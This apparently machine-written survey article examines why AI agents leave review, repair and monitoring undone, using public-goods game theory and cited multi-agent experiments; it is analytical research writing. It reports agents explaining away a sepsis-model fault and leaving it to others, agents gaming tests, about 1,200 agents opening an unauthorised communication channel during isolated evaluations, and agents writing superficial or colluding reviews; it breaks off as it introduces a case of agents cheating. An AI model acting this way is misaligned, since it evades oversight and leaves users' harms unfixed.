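# Under-Provision of Support and Monitoring Roles in Multi-Agent AI Systems

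## Support and monitoring roles, and what it means to under-provide them

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that act in a shared environment or on a shared task, each choosing its own actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents must be able to affect what each other does or knows, whether through messages or shared files. Some agents are language-model agents, which are large language models that plan, use tools and exchange messages over many steps. Others are learning agents, which develop their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

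Most multi-agent AI systems need some work that benefits every agent but brings no extra benefit to the agent that does it, such as checking results, fixing shared tools and answering questions. An agent that does this work has less time for its own task. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents leave this work undone and, where they do, whether it is because each agent favours its own outcome.

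Suppose ten agents share a repository of source code. An operator gives each agent its own tickets (written requests for a fix or a new feature) and scores it on the number it closes. No agent's tickets include reviewing the others' changes or repairing the build (the automatic process that turns the code into a working program) when a bad change breaks it for all ten. An agent also gets no credit for answering another agent's question about how a piece of code works.

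A support role consists of work that improves other agents' results more than the worker's own. It includes repair, such as fixing the broken build; assistance, such as answering the question; and general upkeep, such as documentation, which is support in the narrow sense. A monitoring role consists of checking other agents' work or conduct and reporting or correcting faults, which in the repository means review. These four functions (narrow support, monitoring, repair and assistance) differ in the effort they take and in who benefits, so a group of agents may do well at one and badly at another.

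Real systems come close to the example. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents writing a compiler in one repository. Carlini let each agent choose its next problem but assigned several support roles: one agent merged duplicate code, another wrote documentation, and another criticised the design. The software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on a single web browser. In its early trials, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they made small, safe changes and that "no agent took responsibility for hard problems". Neither Carlini nor Lin describes scoring agents individually, so the neglect at Cursor apparently arose without the incentive in the ten-agent example.

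### Payoffs, public goods and free-riding

An agent's payoff is what it gains or loses from an outcome, as defined by a game, a reward function or the agent's instructions. For the ten agents, the payoff is the number of tickets closed. A working build is a public good because all ten benefit from it whether or not they helped to produce it. An agent that benefits from the build but leaves the work of producing it to the other nine is free-riding.

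The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases where people must contribute a resource from cases where they must restrain themselves, as with pollution. The repository has both, since agents must contribute time to review and refrain from submitting untested changes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a failure of restraint in which agents that shared a job queue of limited capacity, with no other means of coordinating, set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

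An example with invented numbers quantifies the incentive to skip review. Suppose one round of review takes as long as closing three tickets. The first round catches faults, which saves each of the ten agents, including the reviewer, enough rework time to close one more ticket. Later rounds save less time because the worst faults are already gone, but all ten agents still benefit equally.

| Review round | Tickets saved across the group | Tickets the reviewer gives up | Net effect on the group | Net effect on the reviewer |
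|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | +7 | −2.0 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | +3 | −2.4 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2.8 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Here, nobody reviews at equilibrium, because a reviewer gives up three tickets per round and gets back at most one, whatever the other nine agents do. The group optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is two rounds of review. Agents that each maximise their own score therefore finish ten tickets below the group optimum.

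Other support functions create different incentives. If a broken build makes each agent lose five tickets' worth of work and repairing it takes three tickets' worth, an agent gains by repairing it but gains more if another agent does. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Sometimes helping doesn't affect an agent's own payoff, so the payoff gives it no reason to help or refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested that case with eight widely used language models. Agents needed information that other agents held, sending it didn't affect the sender's own payoff, and all the agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Some models still withheld information. Free-riding in the strict sense can't explain this, because the agents gained nothing by withholding it.

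### How much is enough

Under-provision means supplying less of a role than would maximise the group's total result, net of the role's cost. This optimum can be well below the amount of checking that a cautious onlooker would want. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, states the condition that the members' summed valuations of one more unit must equal the cost of that unit. In the table, the sum is ten for the first round of review, six for the second and two for the third. Each round costs three, so a third would be over-provision. If the agents wrote such clean code that even a first round saved only two tickets, the right amount of review would be zero, and having no reviewer would not be under-provision.

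Over-provision also happens. At one stage Cursor's system required fully correct code before every commit (a saved change to the repository). Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single typo could then stall the whole system, while many agents left their tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor also removed an "integrator", a central quality check, because it was a bottleneck for the work of hundreds of agents. Cursor accepted a small, steady error rate, with a clean-up pass before any release. Carlini had a milder version of the problem, with agents spending hours running tests instead of making progress until Carlini added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample.

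It is harder to judge whether Cursor did the right amount of checking. Lin reports that throughput peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour but does not estimate the consequences of the remaining errors, and Fortune (2026) described the system's output as buggy and incomplete. Such errors mattered little in a research browser that Cursor never intended for outside use, but the same error rate in hospital software would call for much more checking.

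The optimum also depends on how agents divide the work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the main code fell steeply as the swarms grew. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. A group that works like this has fewer conflicts to repair and fewer questions to answer, so a low count of helpful acts may only mean that there was little to help with. It may also mean that the agents gave up the gains from building on each other's code. To establish under-provision, a researcher needs to estimate what the missing reviews or replies would have been worth.

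### Three settings

Systems differ in who sets the payoffs and who can change them. The ten agents could be in any of three settings, and whether they neglect shared work may depend on which one.

In one setting, a single designer assigns every role, as in Carlini's project. If the repository has no reviewer, the designer can appoint one, and the interesting question is whether that agent does the job well.

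In another case, a developer trains ten learning agents on separate rewards. All ten may belong to the same company, but if training has rewarded only closed tickets, the agents have had no reason to learn to review work. Reassigning an agent as a reviewer might not change this, because the incentive has become part of its learned behaviour.

In the remaining setting, the agents serve different owners, so nobody can appoint a reviewer for the whole group. Each owner would prefer that another owner's agent do the work of reviewing.

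*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction. It calls failures to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. It counts goals as the same only when the agents have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win therefore have symmetric goals, but not the same goal. By this test the ten agents do not share a goal, even though the same scoring rule applies to each of them, because every agent prefers the outcome in which its own count is highest. An operator who writes one instruction for all ten may easily miss that their goals differ.

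Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination between agents with shared goals to shrink as the agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse when agents' goals differ.

Whether agents share a goal also affects how to measure under-provision. Agents with a shared goal have one total to maximise, but when agents have different owners, adding up payoffs assumes that a ticket closed for one owner is worth as much as a ticket closed for another, which the owners may dispute. A weaker test that avoids this problem is whether the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Hammond and colleagues count any outcome off the frontier as a cooperation failure. By this test, the group has too little review if every owner would gain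 from an arrangement with more of it, regardless of how much weight each owner's payoff gets.

Reid and colleagues instead sort deployments by governance. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. The two schemes only partly overlap, because one organisation can govern all its agents and still give them competing scores. Judging by their consultations with industry in mid-2026, deliberately connected agents were still rare, though agents working for different people in the same firm might meet through shared documents, calendars or codebases. The repository is therefore a fairly ordinary setting for the problem.

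### Why a role stays empty

Suppose that the ten agents do fall short of the optimum and nobody reviews. There are three quite different explanations.

Perhaps no agent's payoff or training favours taking the role over other actions. In the table, the agents' payoffs or training favour closing tickets.

Perhaps no agent detects that the role needs filling. Each agent might test its own change and find that it works, but never run the whole program. Reid and colleagues call this a task verification gap, meaning that no agent checks the system's output against the user's overall task.

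There may also be no agent with the skill, tools or permission to do the work. In Anthropic's game-building trials, one version of the instructions told agents which teams to form, including play testers. The games still had inscrutable interfaces and did not run at human speed. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste in games, which assigning an agent the role of play tester does not improve.

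*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of agents can fall far short even when their interests don't conflict. In one experiment, a lone agent and, separately, a team of one project manager and eight coders were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal incompatible with it, so the builders had to choose a balance. All agents in a team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the lone agent's.

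Agents in teams ran the finished program from end to end less often than lone agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they less often tried to fix it, and some explained the harm away or left it to another agent. In a statistical analysis across five models, testing, discovery and attempted repair together accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and lone agents. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in a second task, a news recommender. The failure to discover the fault comes from not knowing about it. The failure to act is harder to classify, since the coders had the tools to edit the shared files and no private interest to protect. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute it to agents keeping within their assigned tasks, which is often what a user wants. It seems closest to a lack of permission, because an agent that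 regards a fault as outside its authority is in practice unable to repair it.

The experiment compares groups with a lone agent, whose balance between lives and costs is not necessarily the best one for a group. The results also cast some doubt on the hope that miscoordination fades as models improve. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender.

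Observing a group from outside often does not show which explanation is right. The Cursor agents that avoided hard problems might have learned to prefer safe changes, might not have noticed that the hard parts were going undone, or might have been held up by a locking system that reduced the output of twenty agents to that of two or three. Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence. If the cause is incentives, rewarding review should produce reviewers. If it is ignorance, a message saying that nobody has tested the whole program should be enough. If it is inability, neither will help until somebody supplies the missing skill, tool or authority.

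Three views of the problem differ over its usual cause. One is that agents pursuing their own payoffs will free-ride, leaving support and monitoring undone unless something rewards them for doing it. Another is that language-model agents help and warn each other unasked, even where they gain nothing. The third is that an unfilled role is a design fault, which can be corrected by giving a particular agent the job and the means to do it.

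## The view that self-interested agents will leave shared work undone

David Hume made the free-rider argument in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because both know that the project will fail if either backs out. A thousand people are unlikely to manage it, since each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

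In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption in many political theories that people with a common interest would act on it. He argued that large groups fall further short of the best level of a shared good than small ones do, and are more likely to produce none of it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) starts from this claim and investigates why some large groups succeed anyway.

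The reasoning applies when members benefit mostly from what others contribute, when a member would probably lose more than they gain by contributing, and when one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Each member can then reason that it is better not to contribute, because if the others do the work, the good will be produced anyway, and if they don't, one contribution won't be enough to produce it.

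This argument applies to AI agents as well as people. A person who skips a shared chore may feel guilty or lose friends, and people do a lot of shared work because of such pressures. A learning agent rewarded only for closing tickets faces no comparable pressure. In the argument's strongest form, the ten agents in the repository are therefore closer to the textbook case of self-interest than most groups of people are, and a well-optimised agent should neglect review.

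If none of the ten agents reviews anything, the group still has a free-rider problem, even though no agent is free-riding, because there is no review to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this non-production. An operator who looks only for agents that benefit from others' work without contributing would miss it.

### Work where every contribution helps

Economists often formalise the argument as a linear public goods game. Each of N agents starts with the same number of tokens, its endowment, and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed multiplier and pays out in equal shares:

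payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) / N

For AI agents, a token could stand for an hour of computing time and the pot for shared work such as review. With seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, each token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group, but the agent that gave it gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, and so loses about 0.77. Other agents' contributions raise the giver's payoff but don't change this loss. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do.

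The table shows the payoffs when each agent has ten tokens and gives either all of them or none.

| Agents contributing | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 76 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 21.4 | 100 |
| 6 | 13.7 | 23.7 | 106 |
| 7 | 16 | – | 112 |

Self-interested agents end up in the top row, although all seven would prefer the bottom one. This conflict exists whenever the multiplier is between 1 and N. Below 1, the group does better without contributions. Above N, each agent gets back more than it put in, so self-interested agents contribute without encouragement.

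The rounds of code review in the ten-agent repository have roughly this form, with a multiplier of about 3.3 in the first round, 2 in the second and less than 1 in the third.

Part of the group could try to provide the good alone. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a subgroup may benefit from a good even if only its own members contribute to it. In the table, five contributors get 11.4 each, more than the 10 they would get if nobody contributed. But the subgroup has its own free-rider problem. If one of the five drops out, its payoff rises to 19.1, while the other four get 9.1 each, less than if nobody had contributed.

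The formula can mislead when group size changes, because it splits the pot and each extra agent reduces the giver's share. But with shared software, an eleventh agent can use a repaired tool without taking anything from the other ten. Adding agents then leaves each agent's incentive to repair the tool as weak as before, but increases what the group loses if nobody does. Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short can therefore be true even if no individual becomes less willing to contribute.

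### Work that one agent can do for everyone

In the linear game, the last hour of shared work is worth as much as the first, which is often unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of policing. Someone in a country of millions may gain by not paying for the police, but if there were no police at all, the same person might well gain by joining a local vigilante group.

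*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed the extreme case, in which a single contribution is enough. Every agent receives a benefit B if at least one agent volunteers, and zero if nobody does. Each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than B. The game has no dominant strategy, because an agent should abstain if it expects another to volunteer, and volunteer if it expects that nobody else will.

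Suppose that the agents are identical and have no way to coordinate, so that each abstains with the same probability q. An agent that volunteers gets B − c for certain. An agent that abstains gets B unless the other N − 1 agents all abstain too, so its expected payoff is B × (1 − q^(N−1)). At equilibrium these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise every agent would choose the better option every time. Setting them equal gives q^(N−1) = c/B, and so:

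- each agent abstains with probability (c/B)^(1/(N−1))
- nobody volunteers with probability (c/B)^(N/(N−1))

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a set of games for testing language models, uses B = 8 and c = 3. With these values, the equilibrium changes with group size as follows.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Expected group total | Total with exactly one volunteer |
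|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 14% | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 25 | 37 |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 50 | 77 |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 500 | 797 |

A larger group has more potential volunteers, but each is so much less likely to volunteer that the role goes unfilled more often. In the group of ten, about one agent volunteers on average, but by chance none do about a third of the time, and sometimes two or more do the same work. Diekmann noted that payoffs at this equilibrium are very low. Each agent's expected payoff is B − c, or 5, at every group size. It could get the same by volunteering every time, so it gains nothing from having others who could do the job.

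However large the group, the chance of an empty role never exceeds c/B, which is 37.5% here. If raising an alarm uses up a hundredth of what the agent gains from it, the role is empty less than 1% of the time. The volunteer's dilemma therefore predicts serious neglect only when the job is burdensome relative to the volunteer's own benefit. But B counts only the agent's own benefit, and some alarms protect only outsiders. If a leak of customer data doesn't affect any agent's payoff, B is zero and purely self-interested agents will not report it, even if reporting takes very little effort.

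Monitoring includes jobs of both kinds. Reporting a broken build, an expired password or an agent that is deleting shared files fits the volunteer's dilemma, because one report is enough. Code review, testing and spot checks of finished work are closer to the linear game, since each extra check can catch a fault that the others missed. A rule that every change needs two approvals creates a threshold version, which requires two volunteers and no more.

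Theorists disagree about how often each game applies. They have usually treated public goods as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing to cooperate is always an agent's best choice, although everyone would prefer general cooperation. The linear game belongs to this class. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* argues that the volunteer's dilemma describes many social dilemmas better, because agents also lose something when the good isn't produced.

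Searching for a hidden fault falls between the two games, because one success is enough but an agent may look and find nothing. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models a problem with this structure, in which voters put effort into checking a fact and share the answer with their contacts. Having more contacts makes each voter try less hard. Whether the voters end up better informed depends on how the chance of success changes as a search goes on. At equilibrium:

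h × (1 − π) × v = 1

Here v is the value of knowing the fact, π is the chance of learning it, and h is the chance that a little more effort will succeed where earlier effort has failed, relative to its cost. For easy facts, successful searches tend to succeed early, so h is higher at low effort. When voters try less hard, h rises and π must rise with it. For hard facts, h is lower at low effort, so π falls when voters try less hard. If agents behave like Ginzburg's voters, enlarging a team should make it better at noticing crashes and worse at finding subtle security flaws.

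### Monitoring the free-riders

One remedy is for an agent to watch for free-riders and penalise them. This work is itself a public good, because the whole group benefits from it but only the agent doing it spends the effort. An agent that leaves the monitoring or punishment to others is a second-order free-rider.

In the seven-agent game, an agent gains 7.7 by keeping its ten tokens, so a certain fine of 8 would make every agent contribute. If one watcher can detect all free-riders and trigger the fine automatically, each agent's payoff rises from 10 to 16, before subtracting the watcher's cost of watching. This is a volunteer's dilemma with B = 6. At the symmetric equilibrium, nobody watches about 12% of the time if watching costs 1 token, about 81% of the time if it costs 5, and all of the time if it costs more than 6.

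The second-order problem can therefore be much milder than the original one, in which self-interested agents never contribute. It gets worse if a single watcher cannot see everything or has to pay for each fine it imposes. A watcher that has to pay may prefer to ignore offences, and agents that foresee this have no reason to fear it.

The watcher might also do the job badly. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, considers scientific journals in which AI agents write and review the papers. If a journal gives credits for reviewing, agents may write superficial reviews or collude. Törnberg suggests having other reviewers check the reviews, but somebody has to do that work as well. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes's solution to the free-rider problem was a sovereign powerful enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. In a system with a single owner, the operator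 can play a similar part and provide the resources for monitoring from outside the group. Without outside resources, the regress ends only if checking at some level takes so few resources that an agent will do it for its own benefit.

### The argument applied to AI

More broadly, Törnberg worries that AI agents lack some of the things that limit free-riding among people. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, which makes a bad reputation matter less and obligations and sanctions harder to enforce. Science already rewards researchers more for producing papers than for reviewing them. Professional norms of reciprocity have helped to keep reviewing going, and the effort of writing papers has limited how many there were to review. Agents have no established professional obligations and can produce papers far faster than anyone can scrutinise them. Törnberg presents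 these claims as hypotheses to test on matched populations of agents working under different rules.

An agent that its operator could replace tomorrow has little reason to protect its own reputation, but the operator or the model's developer may have a lasting one. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable. This helps where each agent has a known owner, but it helps less with the ten agents in one repository, because their operator would have to punish itself.

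*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) identifies the same incentive in a future marketplace where AI agents hire one another. To rank agents by performance, the marketplace needs telemetry: regular summaries of how many times one agent called another, how many calls succeeded, and how fast, costly and risky they were. Producing these summaries takes computation, bandwidth and time, but the better rankings benefit everyone, so an agent can rely on other agents' reports without submitting its own.

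This resembles the linear game, since each additional report makes the rankings slightly more accurate. Krishanamachari and Rajesh give two more reasons not to report. Honest agents may feel at a disadvantage if they think competitors are lying, and new agents may assume that their few reports will have no effect. They propose rewards for reporting and random audits of 1–5% of the records, so their scheme also needs monitors. They argue from incentives and don't show how many agents would actually withhold reports. The summaries are only a few numbers per hour or day, so reporting might take little enough effort for a marketplace to make it a condition of entry.

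*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies. It treats tests, checking tools and records of past failures as public goods, because much of the benefit goes to firms that didn't pay for them. It concludes that the market systematically undersupplies them. A firm that keeps its failure records secret leaves its competitors to repeat the same mistakes.

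A company can keep its records secret, so they are less like a public good than a working build, which an agent can't stop others from using. This gives the company a private reason to collect records, and Catalini and colleagues advise firms to treat verification as a source of competitive advantage. The likely failure is that each firm builds its own partial collection and shares none of it, which is wasteful but still means that some checking gets done.

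*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In its economic model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that affects every firm becomes more likely. Each owner can pay for verification that reduces diversion but takes the common risk as given, so one would expect owners to buy too little verification.

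However, when all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which makes human workers more valuable to the firms and pushes up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents in the model, which care partly about profit, regain some of their incentive to divert. Pinter finds that extra verification with the same AI capacity doesn't necessarily leave people better off, although a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. This effect depends on wages across a whole economy and wouldn't arise among ten agents in a repository. Still, it shows that an unpaid benefit to others is not enough to establish under-provision.

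### Objections to the argument

The volunteer's dilemma has better equilibria than the one in which every agent decides at random whether to volunteer. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024), in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma*, prove that when agents don't randomise, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes with one volunteer. In their version the volunteers split the cost, but the same proof works for Diekmann's. A sole volunteer that drops out loses B − c, and an agent that joins it takes on a cost for a benefit it would have received anyway. If nobody volunteers, any agent gains by volunteering, and if several do, each gains by dropping out.

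These equilibria also give the group its highest possible total, 77 in the ten-agent example. An operator can reach one by naming an agent to report broken builds. The named agent has no reason to shirk, because it expects nobody else to do the job. For this kind of work, the free-rider argument shows only that uncoordinated agents will fail, and one line of instructions may be enough to coordinate them.

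Naming one agent as the reviewer doesn't help in the linear game. If its payoff is unchanged, the reviewer still loses 0.77 on every token it contributes, so it would stop contributing as soon as it could. And where the agents have different owners, nobody has the authority to name a reviewer.

Self-interested agents can also cooperate in the linear game if it is repeated. Suppose that each of the seven agents contributes everything in each round as long as all the others have done so, and stops for good after a single lapse. An agent that cheats gets 23.7 instead of 16 in that round, but 10 instead of 16 in every later round. It gains nothing by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least 56%. For larger groups with the same multiplier, this threshold rises towards 62.5% but never exceeds it, so in theory even a thousand agents could sustain full cooperation.

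That result assumes that every agent can see what every other agent contributes. Tokens are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether an agent has read a colleague's code carefully or just approved it. Refusing to continue hurts the cheat in an exchange between two parties, but in a large group, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, contributors can't punish free-riders by withdrawing without harming themselves. One malfunctioning agent among a thousand would end cooperation for everybody. A more targeted punishment could also fail, because an agent could escape it by returning under a new identity.

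Cooperation of this kind also requires an uncertain ending. If the agents know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to contribute in it, since there is no later cooperation to protect. That removes the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which one language model cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Teams of agents that disband when a task is complete may often be able to tell when the end is near.

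Human experiments support only part of the theory. Summarising earlier work on the volunteer's dilemma, Ginzburg reports that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but that experiments typically do not find that the good goes unprovided more often. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), however, people played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100, and the rate of volunteering did not steadily rise or fall as groups grew. Raising the cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups, whereas the equilibrium predicts a reduction at every size.

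Ginzburg's explanation is that real contributions can fail. A person has to remember to volunteer and stay focused, so the chance of success rises smoothly with effort instead of jumping from zero to one. A larger group can then do either better or worse than a smaller one. The same would apply to AI agents, since a language model can lose track of an instruction in a long task.

Bergstrom and colleagues offer a different explanation, that some people want to be the one who helps. In their experiment, all but one member of a group received a $10 bonus. Any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, so that the unlucky member would end up with as much as the volunteer. Only the first volunteer paid. People who would rather leave the cost to someone else should wait until the last moment, so the researchers took volunteering at the first possible instant as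 a sign that someone wanted to be the one who helped. The share of participants who did this ranged from 15%, when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, to 36%, when it cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid.

People like this can reverse Olson's prediction about size. Suppose that 15% of people always volunteer and the rest never do. A random pair contains no volunteer 72% of the time, a group of ten 20% of the time, and a group of twenty only 4% of the time. Bergstrom and colleagues think this helps explain Wikipedia and the Linux operating system, to which more than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid work. They add that a minority of eager volunteers is not enough when a task needs widespread participation, as reviewing a large codebase might.

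Large groups of AI agents probably don't have the same protection. A large human group is likely to include an eager volunteer because people differ. Ten agents running on one model with similar instructions differ much less, so if one is inclined to leave a job alone, the other nine probably are too. Their similarity could also lead all ten to volunteer for a job that needs only one.

The most basic objection is that agents may not care only about their own payoffs. The developer of a learning agent chooses its reward and can check whether this premise holds, but nobody writes down a complete payoff for a language-model agent, whose behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 that fits the premise poorly. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised way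 to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. The exchange could still have been self-interested, since each agent may have expected to gain from what the others sent back. But an agent that strictly followed Olson's logic would have read the others' discoveries and posted none of its own.

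## The view that language-model agents help and warn each other unasked

The free-rider argument assumes that an agent compares its payoffs from helping and not helping. Language-model agents may not decide this way, because their developers train them to be helpful, they never spend the payoffs that a prompt describes, and copies of one model may decide as a team. If so, the ten agents in the repository might review each other's code and report broken builds even though only closed tickets count.

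### Helpfulness, and payoffs that exist only in a prompt

Developers usually train a pretrained language model further to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer when comparing them. Raters tend to favour answers that do what the user asked and mention a problem the user overlooked. A message from another agent reaches the model as text, much as a user's message does, so the same habits may carry over to work between agents. An agent would then explain a piece of code to another agent without considering how much of its own work it could have done in that time.

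But developers train models mainly to serve users, which can mean ignoring everyone else. In the sepsis experiment of Srinivasan and colleagues, some agents did nothing about serious faults, apparently because the faults lay outside their assigned tasks. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models sometimes withheld information even when sharing it required no sacrifice.

An agent that gives up four tokens in an experiment loses only a number in a prompt, whereas a person who gives up $4 loses money they could have spent. The number matters to the extent that training or instructions lead the model to pursue it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models contributed to a common pool even when contributing could only lower their payoff, and that most gave less when told that only their own payoff mattered. An operator who tells agents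 to maximise their own ticket counts may therefore create the self-interest that the free-rider argument depends on.

An agent has a limited number of steps, however, and it can't use the steps it spends on review for its own tickets, whether or not it is trying to raise its score.

### Copies that reason as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning to account for cooperation that standard game theory explains poorly. Suppose two agents must each choose a file format, A or B, without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A is obviously the better choice, but an agent that asks what it should do given what the other will do can conclude only that it should match the other. Both choosing A and both choosing B are Nash equilibria, so this reasoning gives no grounds for preferring A.

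A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does its own part. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) describes this as a switch from an individual to a team mode of reasoning, in which a team utility function ranks the outcomes. If that function rises whenever any member does better, the chosen outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.

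In the seven-agent public goods game, the group does best when everyone contributes everything. Bacharach and Sugden differ on what a single team reasoner should do when the others may be selfish. In Bacharach's account, it allows for that possibility and still picks the action that is best for the group. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total whatever the others do, so the agent contributes at a loss to itself even if nobody else does. In Sugden's account, an agent has reason to do its part only if it has some assurance that the others will do theirs.

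Copies of one model might have that assurance. An agent that knows the other six run on the same model, with similar instructions, can expect them to reach the same conclusion it does. Even a selfish agent then has a reason to contribute, because if all seven choose alike, each gets 16 by contributing and 10 by keeping its tokens. This argument, known as superrationality, differs from team reasoning in that each agent still cares only about its own payoff.

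Copies have more trouble with work that needs exactly one volunteer. Ten identical agents may all see that one of them should report the broken build, but have no way to tell which. The best they can do without communicating or using names is to volunteer with the same probability. If q is the probability that an agent abstains, the group's expected total is:

N × B × (1 − q^N) − N × c × (1 − q)

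This is highest when q^(N−1) = c/(N × B). For self-interested agents, B replaces N × B because each agent counts only its own benefit. For ten agents with B = 8 and c = 3, the results are as follows.

| How the agents decide | Chance that a given agent volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Expected group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own payoff | 10% | 34% | 50 |
| All maximise the group's total, using one probability | 31% | 3% | 69 |
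| The operator names one agent | – | 0% | 77 |

Team reasoning would therefore nearly eliminate unreported builds, at the price of some duplicated reports.

Some models have trouble taking different roles. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play one-off games without communication, telling each that the other players ran on the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached it or came close in four. But in games that rewarded players for choosing different actions, several small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) tended to make the same choice as their copies and came close to the worst possible result.

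Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open-weight models in larger groups. One of the games these groups played resembles the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone can benefit from the highest effort any one agent makes. In its two-action version, ten of the eleven models did worse than the Nash benchmark and the other matched it. The good two-player results are also hard to interpret, because the tests identified each opponent as a copy of the model, and a general habit of cooperating could have produced the same scores as reasoning about copies.

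Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models in 20-round public goods games either that their opponent was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was the same model. Telling models they were playing themselves raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points out of 10 when the prompts told both players to maximise their own payoffs, but lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when the prompts told both to put collective welfare first. Team reasoning predicts no such drop, since a model that already aims at the common good should be most ready to rely on a copy of itself.

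Nearly all the differences shrank to less than a point when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and no longer reminded the models who the opponent was. In a further test, four real copies of a model played together. When the models knew about the copies, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more under the collective prompt, but Llama 4 Maverick gave less under the selfish prompt. Knowing about copies evidently affects models, though not in the consistent direction that team reasoning would require.

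### The DeepMind whistleblowers

The main evidence for unasked monitoring comes from a Google DeepMind case study that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published on 3 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers were studying how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned a test of cheating. They ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave them 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved problems. The technology site tbreak adds that the agents had different mathematical personas but the same core prompt, which presented them as peers at a scientific conference.

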